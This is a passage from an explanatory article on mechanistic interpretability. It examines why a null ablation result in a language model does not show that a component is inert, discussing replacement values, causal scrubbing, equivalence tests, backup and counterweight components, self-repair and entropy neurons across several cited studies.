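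They also retested the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. The same circuit scored lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and higher when they computed the mean over more prompts. Its median score was well over 100% when they ablated connections instead of whole components, at the token positions that the circuit specifies.

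Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found a stranger result with the same circuit and with another that compares years. When they replaced activations with those from a slightly altered prompt, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This did not happen when they replaced the activations with zeros.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes a way to separate the effect of losing a component's information from the harm done by a misleading replacement. Optimal ablation replaces the component's output on every input with the single constant that increases the model's average loss the least. This minimum increase is never larger than the increase from zero, mean or resample ablation. Any excess over it comes from the replacement giving the model false information, which the paper calls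 spoofing.

This makes optimal ablation better for showing that a component matters than for showing that it does not. If replacing a component's output with the best constant still raises the loss, the model was using how that output varies from input to input. If the loss does not rise, the component could still be P, Q or A, all of which do something in the computation.

The strongest recent test of whether results depend on the replacement value concerns components with large effects. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M long strings of two symbols in varying proportions and measured how the proportions shifted its preference between two answer words. They selected small groups of attention heads responsible for the shift under four orderings of the symbols, and tried eight kinds of replacement on each group. The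 least effective kind still removed between 52% and 81% of the shift, depending on the ordering. The heads therefore mattered under all eight kinds, although in every ordering at least one kind fell short of the study's 85% threshold for strong removal. The same can't be inferred for heads with weak effects, because changing the replacement could turn a small effect into a null result.

Li and colleagues removed most of the shift when they ablated the same heads at the final position of the prompt, but ablating them only at the positions of the symbols removed between 0.1% and 6% of it. A report that "ablating these heads changed nothing" would have been accurate only for the symbol positions.

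### Causal scrubbing, and why one study stopped short of it

One answer to the problem of choosing a replacement value is to require the model to tolerate many of them. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a whole explanation in this way:

1. The researcher states which components matter for the behaviour and what each one's value means. Everything else counts as irrelevant.
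2. For each component that matters, the researcher swaps in its value from another input on which, according to the explanation, the value means the same thing.
3. For each irrelevant component, the researcher swaps in a value from any input at all.
4. The researcher runs the model with these replacements and measures its performance. If performance falls, the explanation is wrong or has left something out.

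Suppose the explanation is that a neuron's activation is high inside double quotation marks and low inside single ones. Then replacing its activation in one double-quoted string with its activation in any other should not make the network perform worse. If it does, the exact size of the activation carries information that the explanation lacks. For an unexplained component, the third step matters most because it tests the claim that the component is irrelevant against the range of values it actually takes.

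In its full form, the method also treats every path from input to output separately, so one component can receive different replacements along different paths. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which Miller and colleagues say often makes the test impractical.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, ran such a test under unusually favourable conditions. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. To do this, they used an algorithm that froze as many nodes as it could at their mean activation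 while keeping the loss on the task at a target level. The resulting circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models of similar quality. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

The researchers found that freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance, while freezing only the circuit's own nodes severely damaged it. The second result rules out the possibility that the task is so easy, or the model so redundant, that freezing almost anything would leave performance unchanged.

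Even so, Gao and colleagues report that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. They tested the meaning of activations by forcing each node to take one of two values. This often worked, but some nodes have more than two meaningful values. One node in the bracket-counting circuit has three: outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Swapping arbitrary values into the supposedly irrelevant nodes also disrupted the circuits much more than mean ablation did, so they settled for mean ablation.

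Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation against three objections from Chan and colleagues. The mean may be a value the model never encounters, it may affect performance unpredictably, and using it removes variation the model may depend on. Gao and colleagues reply that unfamiliar values should harm performance much more often than they help, so if a circuit still performs well under mean ablation, those values are unlikely to be the reason. They answer the objection about lost variation by citing the second check, in which freezing the circuit destroyed performance.

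The reply is reasonable for the circuit as a whole, but it leaves doubt about the frozen nodes. If a model still works when a node is fixed at its mean but fails when the node takes its ordinary values at random, those values affect something that matters, and the node is not inert. Gao and colleagues also call mean ablation strictly weaker than swapping in arbitrary values, but this is not always true, since component Q would survive the swaps and fail with the mean. The algorithm also rescales and shifts the final logits after freezing the nodes, because the pruned models are often badly calibrated. The poor calibration suggests that the frozen nodes together had some effect on the logits, which the correction partly hides.

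Freezing a node at its mean over the whole training distribution removes everything in its activation that varies across Python code in general. This is an advantage over alternatives such as activation patching between paired prompts. Patching would miss, for example, the part of one circuit that copies a variable's name, because both prompts in each pair use the same name.

### "Not significant" and "shown to be negligible"

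Even after a sound ablation, a result that is not statistically significant does not establish that the component has no effect. Suppose removing a neuron raises the average loss by 0.001 with a standard error of 0.004. The estimate is a quarter of a standard error from zero, so it is not significant by an ordinary test. The test assumes the effect is zero, and a small or noisy experiment rarely provides enough evidence to reject that assumption. A researcher who treats "not significant" as "no effect" can therefore reach that conclusion by using fewer prompts.

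An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter, and then assumes that the true change is at least that large. The data have to rule this out in both directions. At the usual 5% level, this comes to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. For the neuron, the interval is

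0.001 ± 1.645 × 0.004, or about −0.006 to 0.008

The confidence interval around the estimated change of 0.001 lies inside a margin of 0.01, so the experiment has shown that the change is smaller than 0.01 in either direction. The interval extends beyond a margin of 0.005, so with that margin the researcher can't call the effect negligible, but also has no evidence of an effect. Testing about 2.7 times as many prompts would narrow the interval enough to fit inside the smaller margin if the estimate stayed at 0.001.

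| Change in loss | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant? | Within 0.01? | Within 0.005? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | −0.006 to 0.008 | no | yes | no |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0014 to 0.0046 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.020 | 0.015 | −0.005 to 0.045 | no | no | no |

The second row shows a real effect that is negligible by either margin. The third shows an ordinary null result, though the data are compatible with a loss several times larger than either margin.

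A model gives the same output every time it runs on the same prompt, so the standard error here reflects the choice of prompts. Li and colleagues report no confidence intervals over prompts for the symbol orderings that allow only one prompt at each count, because rerunning that prompt would give no information about other prompts.

Shi and colleagues brought significance testing to circuits, using tests that differ in which result they assume at the start. They examined six circuits, two compiled into the weights by hand and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. One test, called equivalence, assumes that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. A circuit passes if the test does not reject this assumption. Despite the name, this is not an equivalence test in the sense above,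 because too little data would let a poor circuit pass. The test also counts only which of the two did better on each prompt, so a circuit would pass if it scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half.

Shi and colleagues also test for independence, starting from the assumption that once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the performance of the full model. As in their equivalence test, a circuit passes unless the data contradict the assumption. They acknowledge that they did not study how often either test misses a real departure from its assumption, so the failures are more informative than the passes. All four circuits from trained models failed the equivalence test, and three of the four failed the independence test.

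Of the tests by Shi and colleagues, the minimality test bears most directly on unexplained components. It assumes that each connection in the circuit matters unless there is evidence otherwise. To get a baseline, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the connections in that path and record the change, repeating this thousands of times. A connection in the original circuit is judged to matter if removing it has a larger effect than removing a random one in over 90% of the comparisons. The circuits for completing names and for comparing years both contained unnecessary connections. Removing about 20% of the connections in the first and 50% in the second had little effect on faithfulness.

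Comparing a circuit's connections with random ones can also make a connection seem important when its effect is tiny. A third circuit, which completes Python documentation, passed the minimality test, yet Shi and colleagues could still remove a few of its connections without affecting faithfulness. The random connections in that small model had almost no effect, so a connection needed only a slightly larger effect to pass. A fixed margin, measured in units of loss, would have avoided this.

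Choosing the margin is harder than applying it. One option is to set it as a percentage of the loss increase from removing something larger. Gao and colleagues wanted to treat one signal in the string-closing circuit as a constant. Doing so raised the loss over the training distribution by 0.000026 per token, while zeroing the attention output that depends on that signal raised it by 0.000147. They called the first increase small, although it is about 18% of the second. If the estimates are precise enough, the simplification would have failed under a 10% margin and passed under a 25% margin.

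Components that each stay within a margin when removed alone may exceed it when removed together. If removing any one of 1,000 unexplained neurons raises the loss by at most 0.01, and their effects add, removing all of them could raise the loss by as much as 10. An auditor who wants to set aside the whole group has to ablate all of it at once and test the resulting change in loss against the margin.

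## Components left out of a circuit: backups and counterweights

Ablating all the unexplained components together will reveal two that back each other up, but it will miss one that backs up a component still in place. In the small network described earlier, A and B both pass on the input u. Suppose a researcher has explained A but not B. Ablating everything unexplained removes B and leaves A, so the answers stay the same and B looks inert. But if A were missing, B would be the only route by which u reaches the output. To check that no other component compensated for an ablation, a researcher has to consider the explained components too.

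### Backup heads and completeness

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022 when they traced the name-completing circuit in GPT-2 small. A few attention heads at the end of the circuit, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over some of the copying. They also found negative name movers, which normally lower the right name's score but lowered it less after the ablation.

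A circuit can leave out the backups and still be faithful, because the name movers do the copying as long as they are in place. So Wang and colleagues also asked whether a circuit is complete. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) restate the definition in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Let G be the full model, C the circuit and K any set of components in the circuit. The circuit is complete if removing K from both leaves them with similar outputs:

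D(C without K, G without K) ≈ 0, for every choice of K

Here D is some measure of the distance between two outputs. If K is empty, the condition is just faithfulness.

In the small network, the circuit made up of A, C and H gives the correct output for all four inputs. When A is removed from both the circuit and the full network, the circuit outputs "no" for every input, but the full network, which still has B, makes no mistakes. From this difference, a researcher who has never looked at B can tell that something outside the circuit can replace A.

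A circuit of 20 components has more than a million possible choices of K, so researchers can only sample them. Chen and colleagues note that too small a sample makes the result unreliable. They use a simpler test that checks only one choice, where K is the whole circuit. They remove the circuit from the model and check whether performance collapses. If it doesn't, components outside the circuit must be contributing.

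### OR gates and AND gates

Chen and colleagues trace most incompleteness to OR gates. An OR gate is active if at least one of its inputs is active, and an AND gate is active only if all of them are. In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share to the output. The table gives each gate's output for two inputs, where 1 stands for an input with its normal signal and 0 for one that the researcher has corrupted.

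| First input | Second input | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Corrupting one input of a working model moves it from the top row to one of the middle rows. The OR gate stays at 1 whichever input the researcher corrupts, so testing each input alone gives a null result, even though corrupting both together would bring the gate to 0. The AND gate drops to 0 in either case, so the same experiment finds both of its inputs.

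A researcher who starts with a corrupted run and restores one input moves from the bottom row to one of the same middle rows. The OR gate now rises to 1 whichever input is restored, and the AND gate stays at 0. The model is in the same state in both experiments, but the researcher compares it with a different starting point. Restoring the head alone had no effect in the earlier Nobel example because that example contained an AND gate. ADDER gates respond whether one input is corrupted or restored.

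Most search algorithms corrupt parts of a working run, so they find only part of an OR gate or miss it entirely. A greedy algorithm tests connections one at a time and discards those that make no difference. When it discards one input to an OR gate, the output comes to depend on the other, so it keeps whichever input it tests last. Faster algorithms use gradients to estimate the importance of every connection from the intact model. Both inputs then look unimportant, so they drop both.

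Even a better algorithm would leave out backups if its goal were to find the smallest faithful circuit. Chen and colleagues show that such a circuit contains every input to each AND and ADDER gate but only one input to each OR gate. The other inputs to an OR gate are backups, and leaving them out makes the circuit smaller without making it less faithful. The smallest circuit whose removal disables the model instead needs every input to an OR gate but only one input to an AND gate. A circuit can therefore be faithful, or disable the model when removed, and still be missing components.

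Chen and colleagues propose running the search in both directions. Connections found only by restoring a corrupted run belong to OR gates, those found only by corrupting a working run belong to AND gates, and those found both ways belong to ADDER gates. The two searches need equally strict cutoffs, or some ADDER connections will end up in the wrong class. In language models, they found that OR gates typically join several routes that serve the same function, while AND gates often join routes that serve different functions needed for the task. Their analysis assumes that the gate feeds directly into the output and that every signal is either present or absent, whereas real components' responses and the compensation researchers have measured vary by degree.

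### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues also found compensation in 2023, when they ablated a Chinchilla language model one layer at a time. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts. Before and after each ablation, they measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 raised the contribution of the attention heads in layer 20. They called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

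When McGrath and colleagues ablated middle layers, where the compensating response was strongest, the attention and MLP layers together restored about 70% of the logit that the top answer had lost. Late MLP layers normally lower this logit, and they lowered it less after an ablation. By layer 23 of 32, this reduced suppression accounted for almost all of the response.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes backup heads. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each training step, which would favour networks with spare parts. But the Chinchilla model compensates for missing parts even though it was trained without dropout. This puzzled McGrath and colleagues, because a model in normal use never loses a layer, so spare parts seem a waste of weights. They conjecture that training may occasionally break a component, which would make spares useful during training.

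They also give a toy model in which an ablation can leave the output unchanged in two different ways. A component x copies an input u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is a later component that can respond to x.

- With self-repair, f is 0 while x is intact and becomes u when x is missing. The output is u + 0 before the ablation and 0 + u after it.
- With erasure, f is always −x. The output is u − u before the ablation and 0 + 0 after it.

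In the first case, the output still contains the signal after the ablation, but the signal comes from somewhere else. In the second, the output never contained the signal because f was cancelling x. A researcher who only ablates x and measures y gets the same null result in both cases.

### Self-repair in ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. On average it made up for only part of the loss, but the amount varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it more than made up for the loss, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

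Some of it involves no other head or neuron. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and every other contribution grows. If r is the old divisor over the new one, then

change in logit = (r − 1) × old logit + r × change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit of 10, and removing it shrinks the divisor enough to scale up the rest by a ratio of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. That drop is almost two-fifths smaller than the expected 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most, though they consider the figure a rough guide. Freezing the divisor during the ablation removes this source of apparent repair.

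Another part of the repair comes from neurons that resemble f in the erasure example. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. The head's direct effect is x, but removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the repair in a layer. For one head in Llama-7B, one of the layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens they examined. But they rarely found the same neurons repairing a head on different prompts. For a head in another model, no neuron was among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens.

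Rushing and Nanda also revisited the backup name movers. In ordinary text these heads sometimes copy names without any ablation, so they are not only backups. One hypothesis is that each layer reduces the error that earlier layers leave in the prediction. If an ablation leaves the name missing, a later head that can copy names then supplies it. This would produce backups without a dedicated repair mechanism. The evidence for this hypothesis is preliminary, and Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against it, including complex circuits whose steps later layers could not easily repeat.

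### Ablation as a dose

Each of these experiments compares only the intact model and the ablated model, so it can't show whether a later component was idle until the signal disappeared or responded in proportion as the signal weakened. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) varies the signal in steps to find out.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct answer. They called these neurons the core.

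If a core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its twin, with midpoint m, they set it to

a(λ) = m + λ(a − a′)/2

The dose λ measures how much of the neuron's signal about truth remains. At λ = 1 the activation is unchanged. At λ = 0 it is at the midpoint and points to neither verdict, and at λ = −1 it takes the twin's value.

Any ordinary ablation also sets the activation to some value v, so it has a dose too:

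λ(v) = 2(v − m)/(a − a′)

Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation then gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, which reverses the neuron's usual signal and makes it four times as strong. On the false statement the dose is +4, so zero ablation makes the correct signal four times as strong instead of removing it. If the activations were 4.1 and 3.9, the doses would be −40 and +40. Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average, though not for every pair, because the average activation over a balanced dataset is close to the midpoint.

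With the core at a chosen dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what a later component contributed. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the twin statement, with the twin's core signal scaled by the same dose, and recorded how much the preference for the right verdict fell. That drop, E, is positive if the component supports the verdict and negative if it opposes it. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, E was close to a straight line:

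E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes independently of the core's signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a positive γ a relay, because it passes the signal on. They call a component with a negative γ a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. The contribution of one counterweight in Gemma rose from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 as they weakened and then reversed the signal.

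They tested 81 directions that the core could influence, each a single neuron or a similar small unit of a head or MLP. For 68 of them, γ was reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the remaining 13 had slopes near zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses (1, 0 and −1) and used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of the range over which a direction's contribution varied. Depending on the model, the lines predicted between 65% and 91% of the variation at the new doses. Slopes were larger where the core's output vector aligned more closely with the weights through which the later component reads the stream. Researchers can use this alignment to choose which components to test before running any ablations, although it does not predict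 the sign of γ.

### Backup or standing opposition?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that what looks like self-repair is the end of an opposition that existed before the ablation. The table compares two invented components, a counterweight with E = −2λ and a backup that switches on when the core's signal is gone.

| Dose λ | Counterweight | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
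| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | 2 | 4 |

Each column rises by 4 from the first row to the last, but the columns differ at the doses in between. Those doses also show that the size of a counterweight's apparent repair depends on the ablation. For the same component, setting the core to its midpoint would give a rise of 2, and swapping in the twin's value would give a rise of 4.

A small ablation effect means different things in the two cases. If a backup took over, another component can also do the removed component's work. With a counterweight, nothing took over that work, because another component was already partly cancelling the removed component's large effect. In the example with x and −0.7x, the loss of 0.3x correctly measures the head's net contribution, but neither the head nor the neuron is inert, since both are active whenever the model runs.

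Removing the backup in the table from the intact model changes nothing, but removing the counterweight raises the preference for the right answer by 2. Searches that keep only components whose removal hurts performance will therefore leave the counterweight out of the circuit. An auditor who then deletes it as unimportant immediately changes the model's answers, whereas deleting a backup does no visible harm until the component it covers for is missing.

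If these components constantly oppose others, that would also solve the puzzle about wasted weights, since a counterweight is active in every normal run. But it is then unclear why a model would learn components that work against each other.

Ahmad and colleagues' evidence rules out a sudden switch for the directions that follow the law, but it doesn't rule out backups. They define a counterweight by its slope, and a component with a negative slope need not oppose anything in the intact model. If own = 2 and γ = −2, the component contributes 0 in the intact model, 2 when the core is at its midpoint and 4 when the core's signal is reversed. It follows the law exactly, and removing it alone gives a null result, but an auditor would call it a backup because it supports the right answer once the core's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues report that some of the directions they tested had no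 measurable effect in the intact model, and that most of the directions they tested responded when they changed the core.

The same ambiguity affects their check on GPT-2 small. Of the ten heads in the name circuit that their intervention could reach, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Negative slopes would fit heads that oppose the name movers, but also heads that already copy names to some extent and copy more as the name movers weaken.

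The study is a preprint that covers one main task and reads the verdict from a single token. The researchers chose directions whose output vectors promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for components in general. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off and the law no longer applies. The researchers attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to the change in the divisor, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. The different interventions may explain this, since swapping in the twin's activation need not shrink the stream as much as deleting a head does.

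### Heads outside the in-context learning circuit

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found a possible use for components that oppose the answer. To study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, they gave the base model Qwen3-4B a dozen labeled sentences and then a new sentence to label. The labels were invented words, such as "foo" or "bar", assigned by sentence type. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy each sentence's type to the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in later layers, called readers, find the labels whose sentences match the new one and copy those labels.

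Another two dozen heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the score of the most recent label. Gao and Gao measured performance by the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Ablating the brakes nearly tripled the average margin but also made the model favour whichever label came last. The brakes correct for the order of the examples, so they have a causal role even though they lower the average margin.

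To test the circuit, Gao and Gao kept the heads they had identified and the late MLP layers. At the last position, they replaced the output of every other head with its output on another prompt that had the same pair of labels. They did not intervene at earlier positions. The table gives the resulting margins, calculated from the differences they report.

| Heads kept at the last position | Labels like "zorp" and "quil" | Labels like "foo" and "bar" |
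|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 identified heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 189 identified heads | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| Random set of about 79 | 0.16 | −0.10 |

Gao and Gao say the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin, but the figures in the table come to 59% for the first kind of label and 49% for the second. The result also depends on the replacement prompts. In an early version, they replaced a head's output with its output on the same sentences under the other pair of labels. The 79 heads then seemed to beat the intact model by 0.49 with "foo" and "bar", but in the corrected test they fell 0.28 below it.

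Using real words as labels, such as "animal" and "food", Gao and Gao found 110 more heads, bringing the total to 189. The added heads barely mattered with invented labels. With all 189 heads, the circuit got a larger margin than the intact model. Gao and Gao count this as a success and call the circuit complete in the layers where the mechanism operates.

The 189 heads and the late MLP layers are enough to pick out the right label. But a faithful circuit has to match the model, and the 189-head circuit matches it less closely than the 79-head one. The 79-head circuit falls short of the model's margin by 0.47 and 0.28, while the 189-head circuit overshoots it by 1.26 and 0.89. The overshoot means the excluded heads are not inert. Replacing just the excluded heads in layers 28 to 35 raised the margin by 0.65 for one kind of label and 0.35 for the other, so on balance those heads reduce the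 margin. A score that penalises a circuit only for doing worse than the model would not reveal their effect.

The early layers have the opposite pattern. Gao and Gao ablated each of the 640 heads in layers 0 to 19 separately, and 636 of them changed the margin by no more than 0.02. Removing all the heads in those layers that were outside the 79-head circuit lowered the margin by 0.29 and 0.16, a quarter or more of its intact value. The heads act as an ADDER gate with hundreds of inputs, each making a tiny contribution to the total, so a test of one input at a time has to be extremely precise to detect any of them.

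Groups of heads can be hard to find even in the layers where most of the computation happens. Gao and Gao removed 288 heads in Llama-3.2-3B one at a time. For 271 of them, the margin changed by no more than 0.03, and the largest change was 0.12. They then used new prompts and removed together the 24 heads that had seemed to lower the margin most. This raised the margin by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

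The members of these groups do not seem to be interchangeable spares. In Qwen3-4B, removing 17 of the 20 strongest readers lowered the margin by 0.89 and 0.50. If the remaining three carried the same information, amplifying them should have restored the margin. Multiplying their output by four left it 0.46 and 0.44 below normal, and multiplying by eight gave a worse result. Gao and Gao infer that the other readers carry information that these three lack.

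### Several faithful circuits

Whether a component falls outside a circuit may also depend on which circuit the researcher happened to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained network has only one circuit for a behaviour, using networks small enough to check every possible candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. When they ran each of its subnetworks on its own, many computed the function without error.

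Méloux and colleagues also found that the same circuit had several consistent interpretations, each of which treated every neuron's activation as the output of a logical operation. They don't think this has to be a problem, because a researcher may be content with any explanation that predicts what the network does and allows people to control it.

A component left out of a faithful circuit is not necessarily inert, because a network can have more than one such circuit. The small network with A and B has two equally good circuits, one with A, C and H and the other with B, C and H. Both give the right answer to every input. If being outside a faithful circuit made a component inert, B would be inert according to the first circuit and A according to the second, yet deleting both breaks the network. When several circuits are available, recording how many of them include a component is more informative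 than checking only one. A component that appears in all of them is much harder to do without than one that appears in half.

Nobody can list every subnetwork of a large language model, so the number of perfect circuits in a tiny network is weak evidence of the number in a large one. But the OR gates that Chen and colleagues found would also allow more than one faithful circuit, since a faithful circuit can include either input to such a gate.

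### Searches that find no backup

Compensation is common, but some components have no known backup. Gao and Gao tested their 189 heads in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. Removing those heads at the last position lowered the margin by 1.00 and 0.61, and removing every head there lowered it by 1.00 and 0.60. If the remaining heads had compensated at all, removing only the 189 should have lowered the margin less. Similarly, in the study of weight-sparse transformers discussed earlier, freezing just the circuit severely damaged performance.

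Rushing and Nanda also mention that previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. Previous-token heads copy information from one token to the next, and induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. The observation is informal, but it suggests that models do not have backups for everything.

Repeated searches have sometimes found no new part of the mechanism. Gao and Gao searched layers 20 to 27 again and found eight heads they had missed, all doing jobs they had already described. Their search of the early layers also found no new part. But a later search using real words as labels found 37 more heads in layers 28 to 35, where they had considered their work finished. Because these searches removed one head at a time, they could not have found two heads that each compensate for the other's removal.

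Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair is usually partial and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so an important head will normally still look important after some of its effect has disappeared. They add that borderline components may end up on the wrong side of the cutoff. Their argument therefore offers little reassurance about unexplained components, many of which are unexplained because their measured effects were too small for anyone to investigate.

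Removing the whole circuit can also miss a backup, because the backup may depend on other parts of the circuit. In the small network, B can replace A only if H is there to read it. Removing A, C and H together makes the network answer "yes" to everything, even though B is intact and would have compensated for the loss of A alone. A researcher could mistake this result for proof that there was no backup. Similarly, a spare name mover can't copy the right name if the researcher has also removed the heads that identify that name. A better test is to remove the circuit one step at a time, taking out all the components that perform that step and leaving the others in place. If the model still does the task, the researcher can remove the unexplained components as well and see whether it fails.

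## Effects that the usual measures do not show

An ablation can also change a model in a way that the researcher's measure misses, even when the ablation is sound and no other component compensates. The third premise behind a null result then fails. Most studies measure the score of the right answer, the average loss over a body of text, or accuracy on a benchmark. A component may instead affect how confident the model is, or what it does on one input in a thousand.

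### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last MLP layer of a language model have unusually large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. Researchers call them entropy neurons. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a confident model has low entropy. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how these neurons affect entropy.

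The large weights were a clue that the neurons matter. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights unless they help reduce the loss. Weights that stay large despite the penalty are therefore probably useful for something.

In GPT-2 small, the final matrix, called the unembedding, turns the 768 numbers in the stream into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues split the 768-dimensional space into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix responds to each. The response drops almost to zero around the 755th direction, so about a dozen directions barely affect the logits. The researchers call the space these directions span the effective null space of the unembedding. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into this space.

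Their output still matters because the model normalises the stream before the matrix reads it. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, the matrix reads only the first, and normalisation divides both by the length of the vector (real normalisation uses a slightly different measure of size). The vector (5, 0) has length 5, so the matrix reads 5/5 = 1.0. If a neuron adds 12 to the second number, the vector becomes (5, 12), with length 13, and the matrix reads 5/13, or about 0.38.

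To see how this affects a prediction, suppose there are two possible tokens, whose logits are 3 times and −3 times the number the matrix reads.

| | Neuron silent | Neuron active |
|---|---|---|
| Number read by the matrix | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Gap between the two logits | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Probability of the top token | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| Loss if the top token is right | 0.002 | 0.095 |
| Loss if the top token is wrong | 6.00 | 2.40 |

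The model's top token is the same with or without the neuron, so accuracy doesn't show its effect. Average loss can also fail to show it. The neuron raises the loss by about 0.092 when the model is right and lowers it by 3.60 when the model is wrong. If the model is wrong one time in forty, these effects cancel, and ablating the neuron would change the loss on every prompt but leave the average unchanged.

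Stolfo and colleagues found the same trade-off in one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small. The neuron slightly raises the loss on tokens that the model predicts correctly and limits the loss on confident mistakes. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicts that "otherapy" will follow "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduces the resulting loss. They averaged the absolute change in loss so that increases and decreases would not cancel out.

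An average over ordinary text can also hide how much a neuron matters in a particular setting. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens of text followed by an exact copy, which makes the model very confident during the second half. They then capped the same neuron's activation at its first-half average, which cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%.

Researchers have described token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often it occurs in the training text. Studies of name completion usually measure the difference between the logits of two names. If the names are equally common, a token frequency neuron moves both logits by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change. The neuron could therefore shift the model's predictions towards common or rare words across the whole vocabulary and still show no effect on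 that task.

### Freezing the divisor

Freezing the normalisation's divisor removes one source of apparent self-repair, as described earlier, but it also hides most of what an entropy neuron does. In the two-number example, ablating the neuron changes the stream from (5, 12) back to (5, 0). With the divisor frozen at 13, the matrix still receives 5/13, so the ablation seems to have no effect. If the model recomputes the divisor, the matrix receives 5/5 instead.

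Stolfo and colleagues used this difference to test their explanation. They replaced neurons' activations with their means on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference to the effect of the replacement for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, but it made the effect much smaller for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction. They found similar neurons in several other model families, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, although the effects varied between models.

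Freezing the divisor can also distort measurements of ordinary attention heads. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) froze the divisor and estimated the effect of every head in GPT-2 small on the correct token's logit. They also measured the actual change by subtracting each head's output from the final stream and recomputing the divisor. The average error was 49% of the average size of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. Baroni and colleagues call the recomputed figure the direct effect, while Stolfo and colleagues use that term for the frozen one, so papers that report a "direct effect" may have measured different things.

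Baroni and colleagues also removed normalisation from GPT-2, which provides another test of the explanation for entropy neurons. They replaced the changing divisor with a constant in one part of the model at a time, fine-tuning after each replacement. Ablating any of three entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

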